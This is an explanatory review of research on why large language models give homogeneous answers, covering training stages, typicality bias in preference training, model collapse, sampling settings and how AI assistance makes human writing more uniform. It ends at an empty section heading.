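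In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) define generative monoculture as a drop in variety from the human-written data available for training to the model's output. To test for it, a researcher chooses an attribute, such as whether a review is positive, and checks whether it varies less in the model's output than in the human-written data. Developers rarely publish their training data, so Wu and colleagues used public collections that the models had probably been trained on.

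For 742 books, one study compared ten reviews from the website Goodreads with up to ten from each of several language models. The human reviews had an average positivity above 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, for only 2.8 per cent of the books. The figure was 82 per cent for Llama 2's chat version, and 100 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the prompt simply asked for a personalised review. When the prompt asked for a review in the style of a particular person, the figure for the two GPT models was still at least 97 per cent.

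Narrowing can also be useful. Wu and colleagues compared human solutions to 100 easy programming problems with code from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Among correct solutions, the models used a narrower range of algorithms and wrote code that a plagiarism detector rated as far more alike. But their solutions were also more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human attempt, and they generally ran faster and used less memory. Most people who need a working program would accept less variety for these benefits, although identical code can also spread the same security flaw.

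### Which claims and topics drop out?

A set of factual answers can look varied but leave out much of what there is to know. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, therefore counted the claims in models' answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy, nuclear weapons and historical events in twelve countries, using 200 differently worded requests per topic. One model split the answers into about 70 million claims, and other software grouped claims that implied each other. They then calculated the effective number of claims, using the formula from the toy example, and compared it with the claims in up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic.

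Search results were more varied than any model's answers. Their effective number of claims averaged 3,110 per topic, about 19 per cent more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages covered less of what search could find. Larger models tended to be less varied than smaller ones, and models given search results with the request were more varied than models that relied on their training.

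This comparison uses documents rather than people's answers to the same requests, so it only partly answers the objection about populations. It is still relevant to someone choosing between a search engine and a chatbot. But few people read 40 pages on a topic or ask about it in 200 ways, so the figures describe what users could find collectively better than what any one user sees.

The models tended to leave out claims found in local-language sources. Wright and colleagues compared the models' answers on topics from eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the answers reflected the English version significantly more, and for none did they reflect the local version significantly more. The requests were in English, so the results don't show what someone asking in the local language would get.

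*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared the climate change solutions suggested by base models from eight open-weight families with those suggested by the finished versions that users normally get. The prompts were 64 variants of a request for the best or most promising approach. The finished versions mentioned renewable energy more often, and political change or alternative economic systems less often. Some narrowing is reasonable, because a request for the best solution invites a conventional answer. But the shift went in the same direction across families, so a user who switched models would often find the same subjects missing.

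Peter and colleagues report that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear. This overstates the change because the figure is an odds ratio. If a base model mentions renewables in 20 per cent of its answers, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by 45, close to the study's estimate for large models, gives 45 to 4, or about 92 per cent. The finished model would therefore mention renewables between four and five times as often. The estimate also compares large finished models with smaller base models, so it includes some effect of size.

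The topics that models favour can change from one generation to the next. The finished versions of the eight families mentioned nuclear power less often than their base models did, but a group of more recent models, including GPT-5-Nano, Claude Haiku and Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned it much more often. Models also don't always prefer technical fixes to political ones. When Peter and colleagues asked about poverty and homelessness, the finished models mentioned universal basic income more often than the base models did, and reforms affecting landlords less often. All of these results measure changes from base models, so they don't show whether a group of people would have offered a wider range of solutions.

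### Are newer models more alike?

The evidence on 2026 models is mixed, partly because different measures give different results. Schaeffer and colleagues reran the repetition test from *Artificial Hivemind* on 15 models, most of them newer, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, so the repetition that Jiang and colleagues measured persisted in newer models.

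Qiu and colleagues offer the most detailed comparison over time. They used 25 measures, including vocabulary, grammar, layout and the way an answer opens and closes. To see how much variety switching models adds, they calculated

N = (R − B) / (R − W),

where W is the average distance between answers from the same model, B is the distance between answers from different models, and R is the distance between random answers to random requests. N is 1 if asking a different model brings no more variety than asking the same one again, and 0 if the two models' answers are as different as random ones. For embeddings, W was 0.101, B was 0.176 and R was 0.895, so N was about 0.91. For overlap in wording it was 0.34, and for the way answers close it was only 0.10. Switching models therefore changes the wording and the manner of an answer much more than its general meaning.

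Across five open-weight families from 2024 to 2026, individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. They also grew further apart from each other on 14 of the 21 between-model measures that changed significantly. Embeddings alone would suggest that models were converging, because the distance between them fell by 10 per cent on that measure, in line with an earlier study by Patel and colleagues that Qiu and colleagues cite. But the distance rose by almost 10 per cent when measured by sentence-by-sentence matching, which agreed better with human readers.

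Wright and colleagues found that the variety of claims within a model grew between late 2022 and 2025 in every family except Qwen. Qiu and colleagues found growing repetition, but they sent the same request again and again, while Wright and colleagues varied the wording. The results may differ because newer models respond more to how a user phrases a question.

Most of the models in Qiu and colleagues' study were small, because the method needs at least 30 answers per model to every request and large commercial models are expensive to run. Parikh's results cover large models, but only for one-word answers. Newer GPT models gave more common answers, going from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for a version of GPT-6.1, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen showed the same trend. Claude did too at first, falling from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, but the figure rose again to 1.98 for Claude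 Sonnet 5.5.

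## Why do language models give such similar answers?

A language model goes through several kinds of training before anyone chats with it, and each could narrow the range of its answers. Pretraining on web text produces the base model. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers that people or other models wrote. Preference training then rewards answers that raters like. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where software can check the result. After training, sampling settings affect which of the possible answers a user gets.

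A language model may repeat its own answers for one reason and match other models' answers for another. Something in its own training could lead it to give the same few answers repeatedly. For other companies' models to give those same answers, the models' training must have something in common.

### Overlapping web data

The big developers all train their base models on large parts of the public internet. If many people online have compared time to a river, each base model should give that comparison a high probability, whoever built it.

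Shared training data plausibly makes models answer alike, but its effect is hard to isolate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. It lists shared training data as one possible explanation, alongside similar preference training and similar network designs, but the comparison can't separate them. Doing so would require training several models that differ only in how much of their training text overlaps. No such experiment seems to have been published, so the size of the effect is unknown.

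Web data can't explain all the similarity, because models also share habits that are rare on the web. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, 5,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", and more than half had a lighthouse. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in contemporary novels and 4.0 in the web fiction used to train the Allen Institute's model, Olmo 3.

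### How preference training can narrow answers

Preference training usually has two aims. It tries to raise the average reward of the model's answers, and it penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the same model before this stage. Training looks for the probabilities π that maximise the average of

r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving it, and β is the strength of the penalty.

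At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no improvement. This is only possible if the expression above has the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Preference training leaves the ratio of two answers' probabilities unchanged if they earn the same reward. With fair raters, it would therefore make bad answers rarer without reducing the variety among equally good ones.

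Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add the assumption that raters also like typical text, which they call typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under the reference model, so the reward becomes r(y) = u(y) + α ln π_ref(y), where u(y) is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the solution gives

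π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so their relative probabilities depend only on the reference probability raised to a power greater than 1. Suppose a reference model assigns probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent to four equally good metaphors for time. If α/β is 2, the power is 3, and the probabilities become 64, 27, 8 and 1 per cent.

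| α/β | River | Thief | Weaver | Rubber band | Chance that two such models agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 39% |
| 2 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 49% |

The bias has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but it acts on whole answers rather than one word at a time. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) narrows the answers further because it lets the raters' preferences influence the model more.

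The last column assumes that both companies started from the same probabilities. If the second company's reference model ranked the four metaphors in the opposite order, the chance of agreement would fall from 20 per cent to about 6. Typicality bias makes any single model more repetitive, but it makes different models more alike only if they already gave similar answers the highest probabilities.

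### Do raters really favour typical text?

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same request and rated equally correct. Raters tended to find the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, another base model. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical by this measure had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful.

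In four more datasets, raters preferred the more probable answer about 54 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of these datasets, so automated raters may also favour more probable answers.

The tendency looks real, but it may not all be bias. Correctness is only one part of quality, and a more typical answer may also be clearer or better organised, which raters ought to reward. We also can't use the estimate of 0.57 to calculate how much narrower a model will become, because it is based on the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. The α/β of 2 in the example is only an illustration.

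### At which stage does variety disappear?

Typicality bias in preference data was probably not the main cause of lost variety in Tulu 3, because most of the loss came before raters' preferences played any part. The model's developers released a copy after each training stage, and Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from these copies. On a scale where 100 per cent would mean unrelated poems, the base model scored 45.4 per cent. The score fell to 20.8 per cent after instruction tuning, then roughly halved to 10.8 per cent after preference training.

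Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied two versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, from summarising news to writing stories. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next words at each step of an answer. They found that training after pretraining typically cut this number by a factor of two to five, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

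The studies measure variety differently, so the figures below are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Source | Loss in instruction tuning | Loss in preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 70B | Zhang and colleagues | 54% | 22% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | Karouzos and colleagues | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | Karouzos and colleagues | 38% | 23% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | Yang and colleagues | 42% | 21% |
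| OLMo 2, 13B | Yang and colleagues | 15% | 26% |

Instruction tuning did more of the narrowing in four of the five cases, but this doesn't always hold. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and preference training removed it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), instruction tuning can leave a model either less or more varied than the text it is supposed to match, depending on the model and the data. The order of the stages also matters. Olmo 3 Think had lost so much variety before preference training that this later stage could remove little more.

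Reinforcement learning can preserve most of the variety in a model's answers. Versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept an average of 93 per cent of its variety. But they solved only 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 per cent for Olmo 3 Think.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To measure how much, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers only. On one programming test, less than a tenth of the narrowing remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong programs. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent remained. Stories have no wrong answers to remove, but the effective number of different stories in 16 attempts still fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet an automated judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97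 per cent of the time.

### Did base models already have the same favourites?

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that later training mostly reveals a similarity that pretraining already produced. They measured the similarity of repeated answers to the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had used. After instruction tuning, average similarity was already 0.79 and 0.81 for two sizes of Olmo 3, and preference training added only about 0.03.

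For two sizes of Tulu 3, however, the average rose from 0.71 and 0.73 after instruction tuning to 0.80 and 0.82 after preference training. Fortier and colleagues call the later increases modest, but the scores after instruction tuning are about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas. If the two sets of scores are comparable, Tulu 3 didn't repeat itself much until preference training.

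The more informative experiments are about metaphors. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the small Llama 3.1 base model on 950 ordinary instructions with answers, plus 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 metaphors used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images that the model later favoured for them. Even so, in 100 attempts at each topic, the fine-tuned model's most common image appeared 39 per cent of the time on average. The model couldn't have learned these images from the fine-tuning data, which suggests that it had learned them in pretraining.

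Next, the researchers added one metaphor about each topic to the fine-tuning data. When this metaphor used the model's existing favourite, the favourite's average share rose from 39 to 69 per cent. When it used a food, as in "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", the model did not reproduce it and mostly kept using its old favourites.

Three base models without fine-tuning gave varied and rather messy answers to the bare prompt "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". When "Sure! Happy to help." was added in front of it, the same models became much more repetitive. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87 per cent of attempts, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Three organisations trained these models separately, so the matches are some of the better evidence that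 pretraining makes different models likely to give the same answers.

But a base model's most common answers vary with the prompt. When the prompt began with three well-known metaphors, Llama 3.1 used the river metaphor 82 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent when the three were less conventional. Fine-tuning also changed some of the most common answers. For example, the Llama base model most often called language a bridge, while the fine-tuned version most often called it a map.

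Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a pattern but can't introduce one, though their own results don't quite support this. Their model learned the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times among roughly a thousand examples. They regard even one copy as a strong intervention, but commercial training sets are far larger and could easily contain the same unusual pattern many times.

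It is also unclear how much of the similarity comes from human writing. All three base models were built when the web already contained a lot of chatbot text. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to become repetitive, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining may have included more chatbot-style examples. Testing base models from before ChatGPT would help settle this.

### Can alignment training also be to blame?

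In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) attribute lost variety to preference training, which they call alignment. They used models with seven billion parameters to simulate groups of people, either by raising the temperature or by giving each simulated person a background, such as an age, a home town and a job. They asked each simulated person which colour they associated with words like "chalk", and which of two animals or politicians was more like a third.

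To find out whether the simulated people had stable differences, as real people do, the researchers asked each one the colour question twice and compared the variation within individuals with the variation between them. Real people scored 15.82 on this measure, and every model scored much lower. Models with preference training scored about 0.5 lower than models without it. For animals and politicians, preference training lowered the estimated probability that a group had more than one concept of the same thing by about 8 percentage points. Among real people, that probability was 43 per cent for animals and 69 per cent for politicians.

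Both effects are statistically clear, but on the colour test the effect is tiny compared with the gap between models and people. The comparison also provides little evidence about base models, because the only one in the study, Llama 2, gave too many unusable answers and was excluded. The remaining comparison was between instruction-tuned and preference-trained models, and the two models in a pair sometimes came from different developers who had used different fine-tuning data.

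Both groups can be right, because they studied different steps. In the formula above, the reference probabilities determine which answers a model favours, and the power determines how strongly it favours them. Fortier and colleagues found evidence that some favourites come from pretraining, while Murthy and colleagues found evidence that preference training concentrates answers further. Fortier and colleagues' similarity scores also rose after preference training in all four of their models.

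Yang and colleagues let a large base model write answers but had a small instruction-tuned model supply a word whenever the base model was unsure, which happened mostly near the beginning. The base model's branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words, then fell quickly. A few words in the style of a chatbot were enough to steer it into a narrow range of answers that it could already produce. This supports the idea that later training partly selects among behaviours the base model already has, though it may also add new ones.

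### Learning from other models

Distillation is another possible cause. If several companies train on answers from the same few teacher models, their own models may become alike even where their web data differs.

The comparison between two versions of Olmo 3, Think and Instruct, comes closest to testing this. Think learned from about 2.3 million answers by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety. Instruct learned from a broader mix that included answers from several OpenAI models, and after instruction tuning it had 38 per cent less variety than the base model. Instruct had started from the already narrowed Think model, so the broader data restored some of the variety. But the two datasets also differed in their tasks and in whether they included reasoning, so the number of teachers may not explain the difference. Karouzos and colleagues also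 measured only how much each version repeated itself, so their results can't show whether models trained on the same teacher's answers resemble one another.

The lighthouse stories suggest how a habit could spread between companies. Hamilton and Mimno searched the data that Olmo 3 learned from after pretraining and found 78,958 stories, 3,053 of which contained any of the 11 words. The words appeared in 3 per cent of stories in the instruction-tuning data, 8 per cent in the preference data and 11 per cent in the reinforcement learning data. Since other models wrote much of Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data, some of these stories may themselves be imitations. Hamilton and Mimno think all four companies probably used similar preference data, but they could examine only Olmo's.

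Hamilton and Mimno offer a guess at how 4 per cent of the stories could come to dominate. Many of the other stories featured copyrighted characters or adult content, and later training may have taught the model to avoid both. A lighthouse keeper called Elias would then be a safe choice. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* overstates this work by calling it an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno found where the words occur, but they didn't retrain the model without those stories to see whether Elias disappeared.

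### Model collapse

Variety could also keep shrinking if each generation of models is trained on the output of the one before. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained this way gradually lost the rare parts of the original data, an effect they called model collapse.

Rare answers can disappear when a new model learns from an old model's answers. Suppose 1 per cent of the old model's answers compare time to a rubber band, and the new model learns only from a sample of 100. The chance that none of the 100 mentions a rubber band is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. In that case, neither the new model nor later models trained only on its answers can learn the comparison. Common answers are much less likely to be lost, so over many generations the data drifts towards them.

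The example assumes that developers throw away the original data each time. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) examined what happens if they keep it and add each generation's output to the pile. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, the effect on the error is easy to write down:

- If each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows like 1 + 1 + 1 + …, without limit.
- If the data is purely synthetic but its amount grows with each generation, the error grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is slower but still has no limit.
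- If real and synthetic data accumulate, the error grows like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times the original error.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this limit. It treats accumulation as the much more realistic assumption, and developers do still have the older web data.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) replied that mixing in real data generally isn't enough, and that the harm persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that a fixed share of real data is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary. When data accumulates, the real share falls towards zero, yet the error stays within its limit.

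Much of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts error as collapse only if it grows without limit, while a stricter definition counts any increase. An error 1.64 times the original would be collapse only under the stricter definition. *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers have used eight definitions, including the loss of rare data and the loss of whole categories.

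By 2026 there was less dispute about the extreme case, in which no real data is kept. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is then unavoidable for data with a bell-shaped distribution, and finds that keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the result.

The more relevant question for homogenisation is now what happens when developers filter synthetic data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated a filter that keeps samples close to a reference set. Accumulated data kept its original spread without the filter, but with it a measure of the spread fell from about 2.0 to 0.24, even though no old data was thrown away, and rare groups became rarer. A developer who keeps only answers that an existing model rates highly is applying roughly this kind of filter. Unusual answers could then disappear while average error remains acceptable. But the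 simulations used simple distributions and don't establish that model collapse has contributed to the similarity of today's chatbots.

### Sampling settings

Raising a model's temperature or letting it choose from a wider range of words makes its answers somewhat less repetitive. In the metaphor experiment by Fortier and colleagues, the average share of a topic's most common image fell from 39 to 28 per cent when they raised the temperature from 1 to 1.2, and to 30 per cent when they stopped excluding unlikely words. The share rose to 48 per cent when they excluded more unlikely words, but the most common image itself almost never changed under any of these settings.

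Settings matter less once a model has been through later training, because few plausible alternatives remain. Yang and colleagues tried four combinations of settings on science and mathematics questions. Compared with the default settings, accuracy fell by up to 19 per cent for a large Llama 3 base model, but by only 3 per cent for the version with later training. The difference was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, at 31 per cent for the base version and 20 per cent for the one with later training.

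*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls, although the requests called for each option to come up equally often. For some requests, the odds of the more likely option over the alternative were more than a million to one, a gap of more than 14 on a natural logarithmic scale. A temperature of 2 would halve a gap of 14 to 7, leaving odds of about 1,100 to one. Reducing the odds to two to one would take a temperature of about 20, at which nonsense would also become likely.

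Turning off step-by-step reasoning doesn't restore variety either. When Karouzos and colleagues did this with Olmo 3 Think, its answers stayed about as similar and became less accurate. But models may still be capable of variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked Tulu 3 for several poems with a probability for each, instead of one poem at a time, it regained about two-thirds of the base model's variety.

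## Does people's own work become more alike when they use these models?

People can ignore a language model's answer, edit it or ask for another, so similar answers needn't make people's work similar. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha showed a group of writers 12,015 suggestions as they typed, and the writers accepted only 1,476. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave 55 people a chatbot to help with an essay, and 12 refused to let it write any of the text.

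How alike people's work becomes depends heavily on how much of the model's output they keep. Suppose a chatbot offers everyone the same opening joke for a wedding toast, and each person decides independently whether to use it. If one in five keeps the joke, only 4 per cent of pairs of toasts will share it (0.2 × 0.2). If nine in ten keep it, 81 per cent will. Rejected suggestions can also make work more alike, since someone who turns down a joke about the groom's cooking may write a different one on the same subject. To find out what happens in practice, researchers have to compare finished work by people working with and without a model.

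### Better stories that are more alike

In an early experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. Of the 198 people who could ask GPT-4 for ideas, 175 did.

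Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had had help. Access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1 per cent and of usefulness (suitability for the audience and for publication) by 9.0 per cent. A single idea brought smaller gains. The benefit went mainly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing. The test asked them to name ten unrelated words, a task Wenger and Kenett later gave to chatbots.

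Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity was 0.87 points higher when writers could get one idea from GPT-4, and 0.72 points higher when they could get up to five, than in the group without AI. Scores in the group without AI spanned 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range. The range is an unreliable basis for comparison because it depends on the two most extreme stories, but the effect was clearly small. Stories by writers with access to GPT-4 were also about 5 per cent closer to its ideas than the other stories, which suggests that writers stayed near their starting point.

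The stories could seem more novel and still be more alike because each reader rated only six of them, and a plot can seem fresh to someone who hasn't read the many others like it. Readers as a group lose variety even though each writer gets a better story. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off.

Later experiments have mostly had similar results. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing people working with generative AI and people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives an average effect of d = 0.334, meaning similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. If the scores followed bell curves, a random score from the AI group would be higher than a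 random score from the other group about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI made no difference. The result held up in several alternative analyses, and a tendency to publish only positive findings didn't explain it. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), also found that people working with AI produced slightly more creative work but less diverse ideas.

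The effect was strongest when people had to generate ideas for a defined problem. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of improving public transport, in contrast to an open-ended task such as listing uses for a paperclip. People may rely more on a model's suggestions when the task calls for a workable solution. A few of the studies compared essays or artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and also found a small loss of variety. In another small group of studies, people's ideas stayed more alike on later tasks done without AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat both findings as tentative.

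### Whose style do writers move towards?

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 60 people in India and 58 in the United States each wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For 65 of the writers, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words whenever they paused. The first food it suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

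The low acceptance rate understates how much the suggestions contributed to the texts. Writers dismissed most of the rejected suggestions within half a second by carrying on typing, but the accepted ones still made up 53 per cent of the average Indian text and 42 per cent of the average American one. Indian writers also had to edit suggestions slightly more often than American writers, and each suggestion they accepted saved them less time.

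The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. To see whose writing had changed, Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who had AI in one country with writers who didn't in the other. AI brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to American writing done without AI, and American writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to Indian writing done without it. Both shifts are small. The statistical tests also treat each pair of texts as a separate observation, although every text belongs to dozens of pairs, so the results look more certain than they are.

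Agarwal and colleagues trained software to tell whether an Indian or an American had written a text. It was right about 83 per cent of emails written without AI but only 60 per cent of those written with it, barely better than the 55 per cent it would get by always guessing "Indian". The emails are more convincing evidence than texts about food or festivals. They were requests for leave, so the writers' phrasing must have converged as well as their subject matter. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because AI reduced errors by about the same amount in both countries.

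It is less clear whether the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indian writers picked sushi with AI, and none did without it. The share who wrote about an Indian public figure fell from 54 to 44 per cent, but the groups contained only 24 and 36 people. The share who chose Christmas hardly changed. The clearest difference was in the detail. Without AI, one writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali, while descriptions written with AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

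Convergence can help some writers. Without AI, Indian writers repeated words more than American writers did, and with AI that difference disappeared. In *Bridging Language Barriers*, Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025) found a similar convergence in vocabulary between native and non-native English speakers in academic writing, and they see this as a way for language models to reduce non-native speakers' disadvantage. A researcher whose English might put off reviewers has good reason to want this help, but may not want it to make an account of Diwali read like an account of any holiday.

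### Did published writing become more uniform after ChatGPT?

The largest study of writing outside the laboratory is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. Its three studies cover more than 880,000 texts.

Sourati and colleagues began with 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. They scored every text for the complexity of its writing and calculated how widely the scores spread each month, measured by their variance. Variance falls when people write at a more similar level of complexity, whether that level is high or low. They then tested whether the variance changed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and whether the share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written helped predict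 later variance.

| Texts | Trend in variance before ChatGPT | Immediate change at launch | Change in trend after launch | Did AI use predict later variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear change | Downwards | Yes |
| Patch news | Slightly upwards | Sharp drop | Downwards, barely significant | No |
| Paper abstracts | Downwards | No clear change | More steeply downwards | Yes |

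The change in trend is fairly good evidence that something happened around the time of ChatGPT's launch. Abstracts, for example, were already becoming more uniform, but they did so nearly three times as fast after the launch. The data can't show that ChatGPT was responsible, because there is no comparison group of similar writers without access to it. A change in who posts stories or writes papers could have had the same effect.

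The news articles fit the explanation worst. They are the only texts with a sudden drop at ChatGPT's launch, when few reporters can have started using it, and the only ones in which AI use didn't predict later variance. The news data also end a year after the launch.

The prediction test, known as a Granger causality test, measures whether past AI use improves a forecast of variance already based on past variance. Despite its name, it can't rule out a third factor that affects both. For Reddit, the test used the previous 20 months of each series, so it had to estimate about 40 numbers from 63 months of data. The detector is another difficulty, because it classes a text as AI-written if the text is predictable to a language model. If people began to write more conventionally for some other reason, the detector might class more texts as AI-written while the variance fell. Its false-alarm rate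 was below 1 per cent in earlier tests, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

Sourati and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids these problems. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The reported fall of 21 to 50 per cent in variance comes from these rewrites, not from the texts people published before and after the launch. With the two main instructions, to rephrase a text or to correct its grammar, variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text. It rose by about a quarter in one of the other two, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

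The experiment shows that a model's rewrites make style more uniform. But it counts every rewrite in full, whereas real writers can reject a rewrite or keep only a sentence of it. The published texts reflect those choices, but we can't tell from them who used a model. A study that followed the same writers before and after they started using one, alongside others who didn't, would give a better estimate of the effect in everyday use.

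### What a rewrite removes

More uniform writing also makes it harder to tell what kind of person wrote a text. In their second study, Sourati and colleagues used texts by people whose age, politics, personality or moral values they knew. They trained software to infer these traits from the original texts, then applied it to versions that a model had rewritten. They scored the software by F1, which combines what share of a group's members it finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group.

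| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing | Loss of the advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

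The study's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), reports an average loss of six percentage points. This is substantial because the software wasn't much better than guessing to begin with, and rewriting removed between a third and most of that advantage. Part of the loss may have occurred because the software had learned only from original texts, and it might do better if it also learned from rewritten ones. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate software on the texts written with AI.

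When texts had been rewritten, the software also more often guessed that the writers were older, male or Democrats, and it rated them as less empathetic but more concerned with morality. An employer or psychologist who uses such software could therefore reach wrong conclusions about people, as well as less certain ones.

In the third study, Sourati and colleagues looked at links between writers' traits and the kinds of words they used. Some links clearly weakened in the rewritten texts. Women used more words for negative emotions than men by 0.25 standard deviations in the original texts, but by only 0.09 in the rewritten ones. Other links that the researchers count as lost had hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, a trivial difference that was still enough to make it statistically insignificant.

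### Does the meaning survive?

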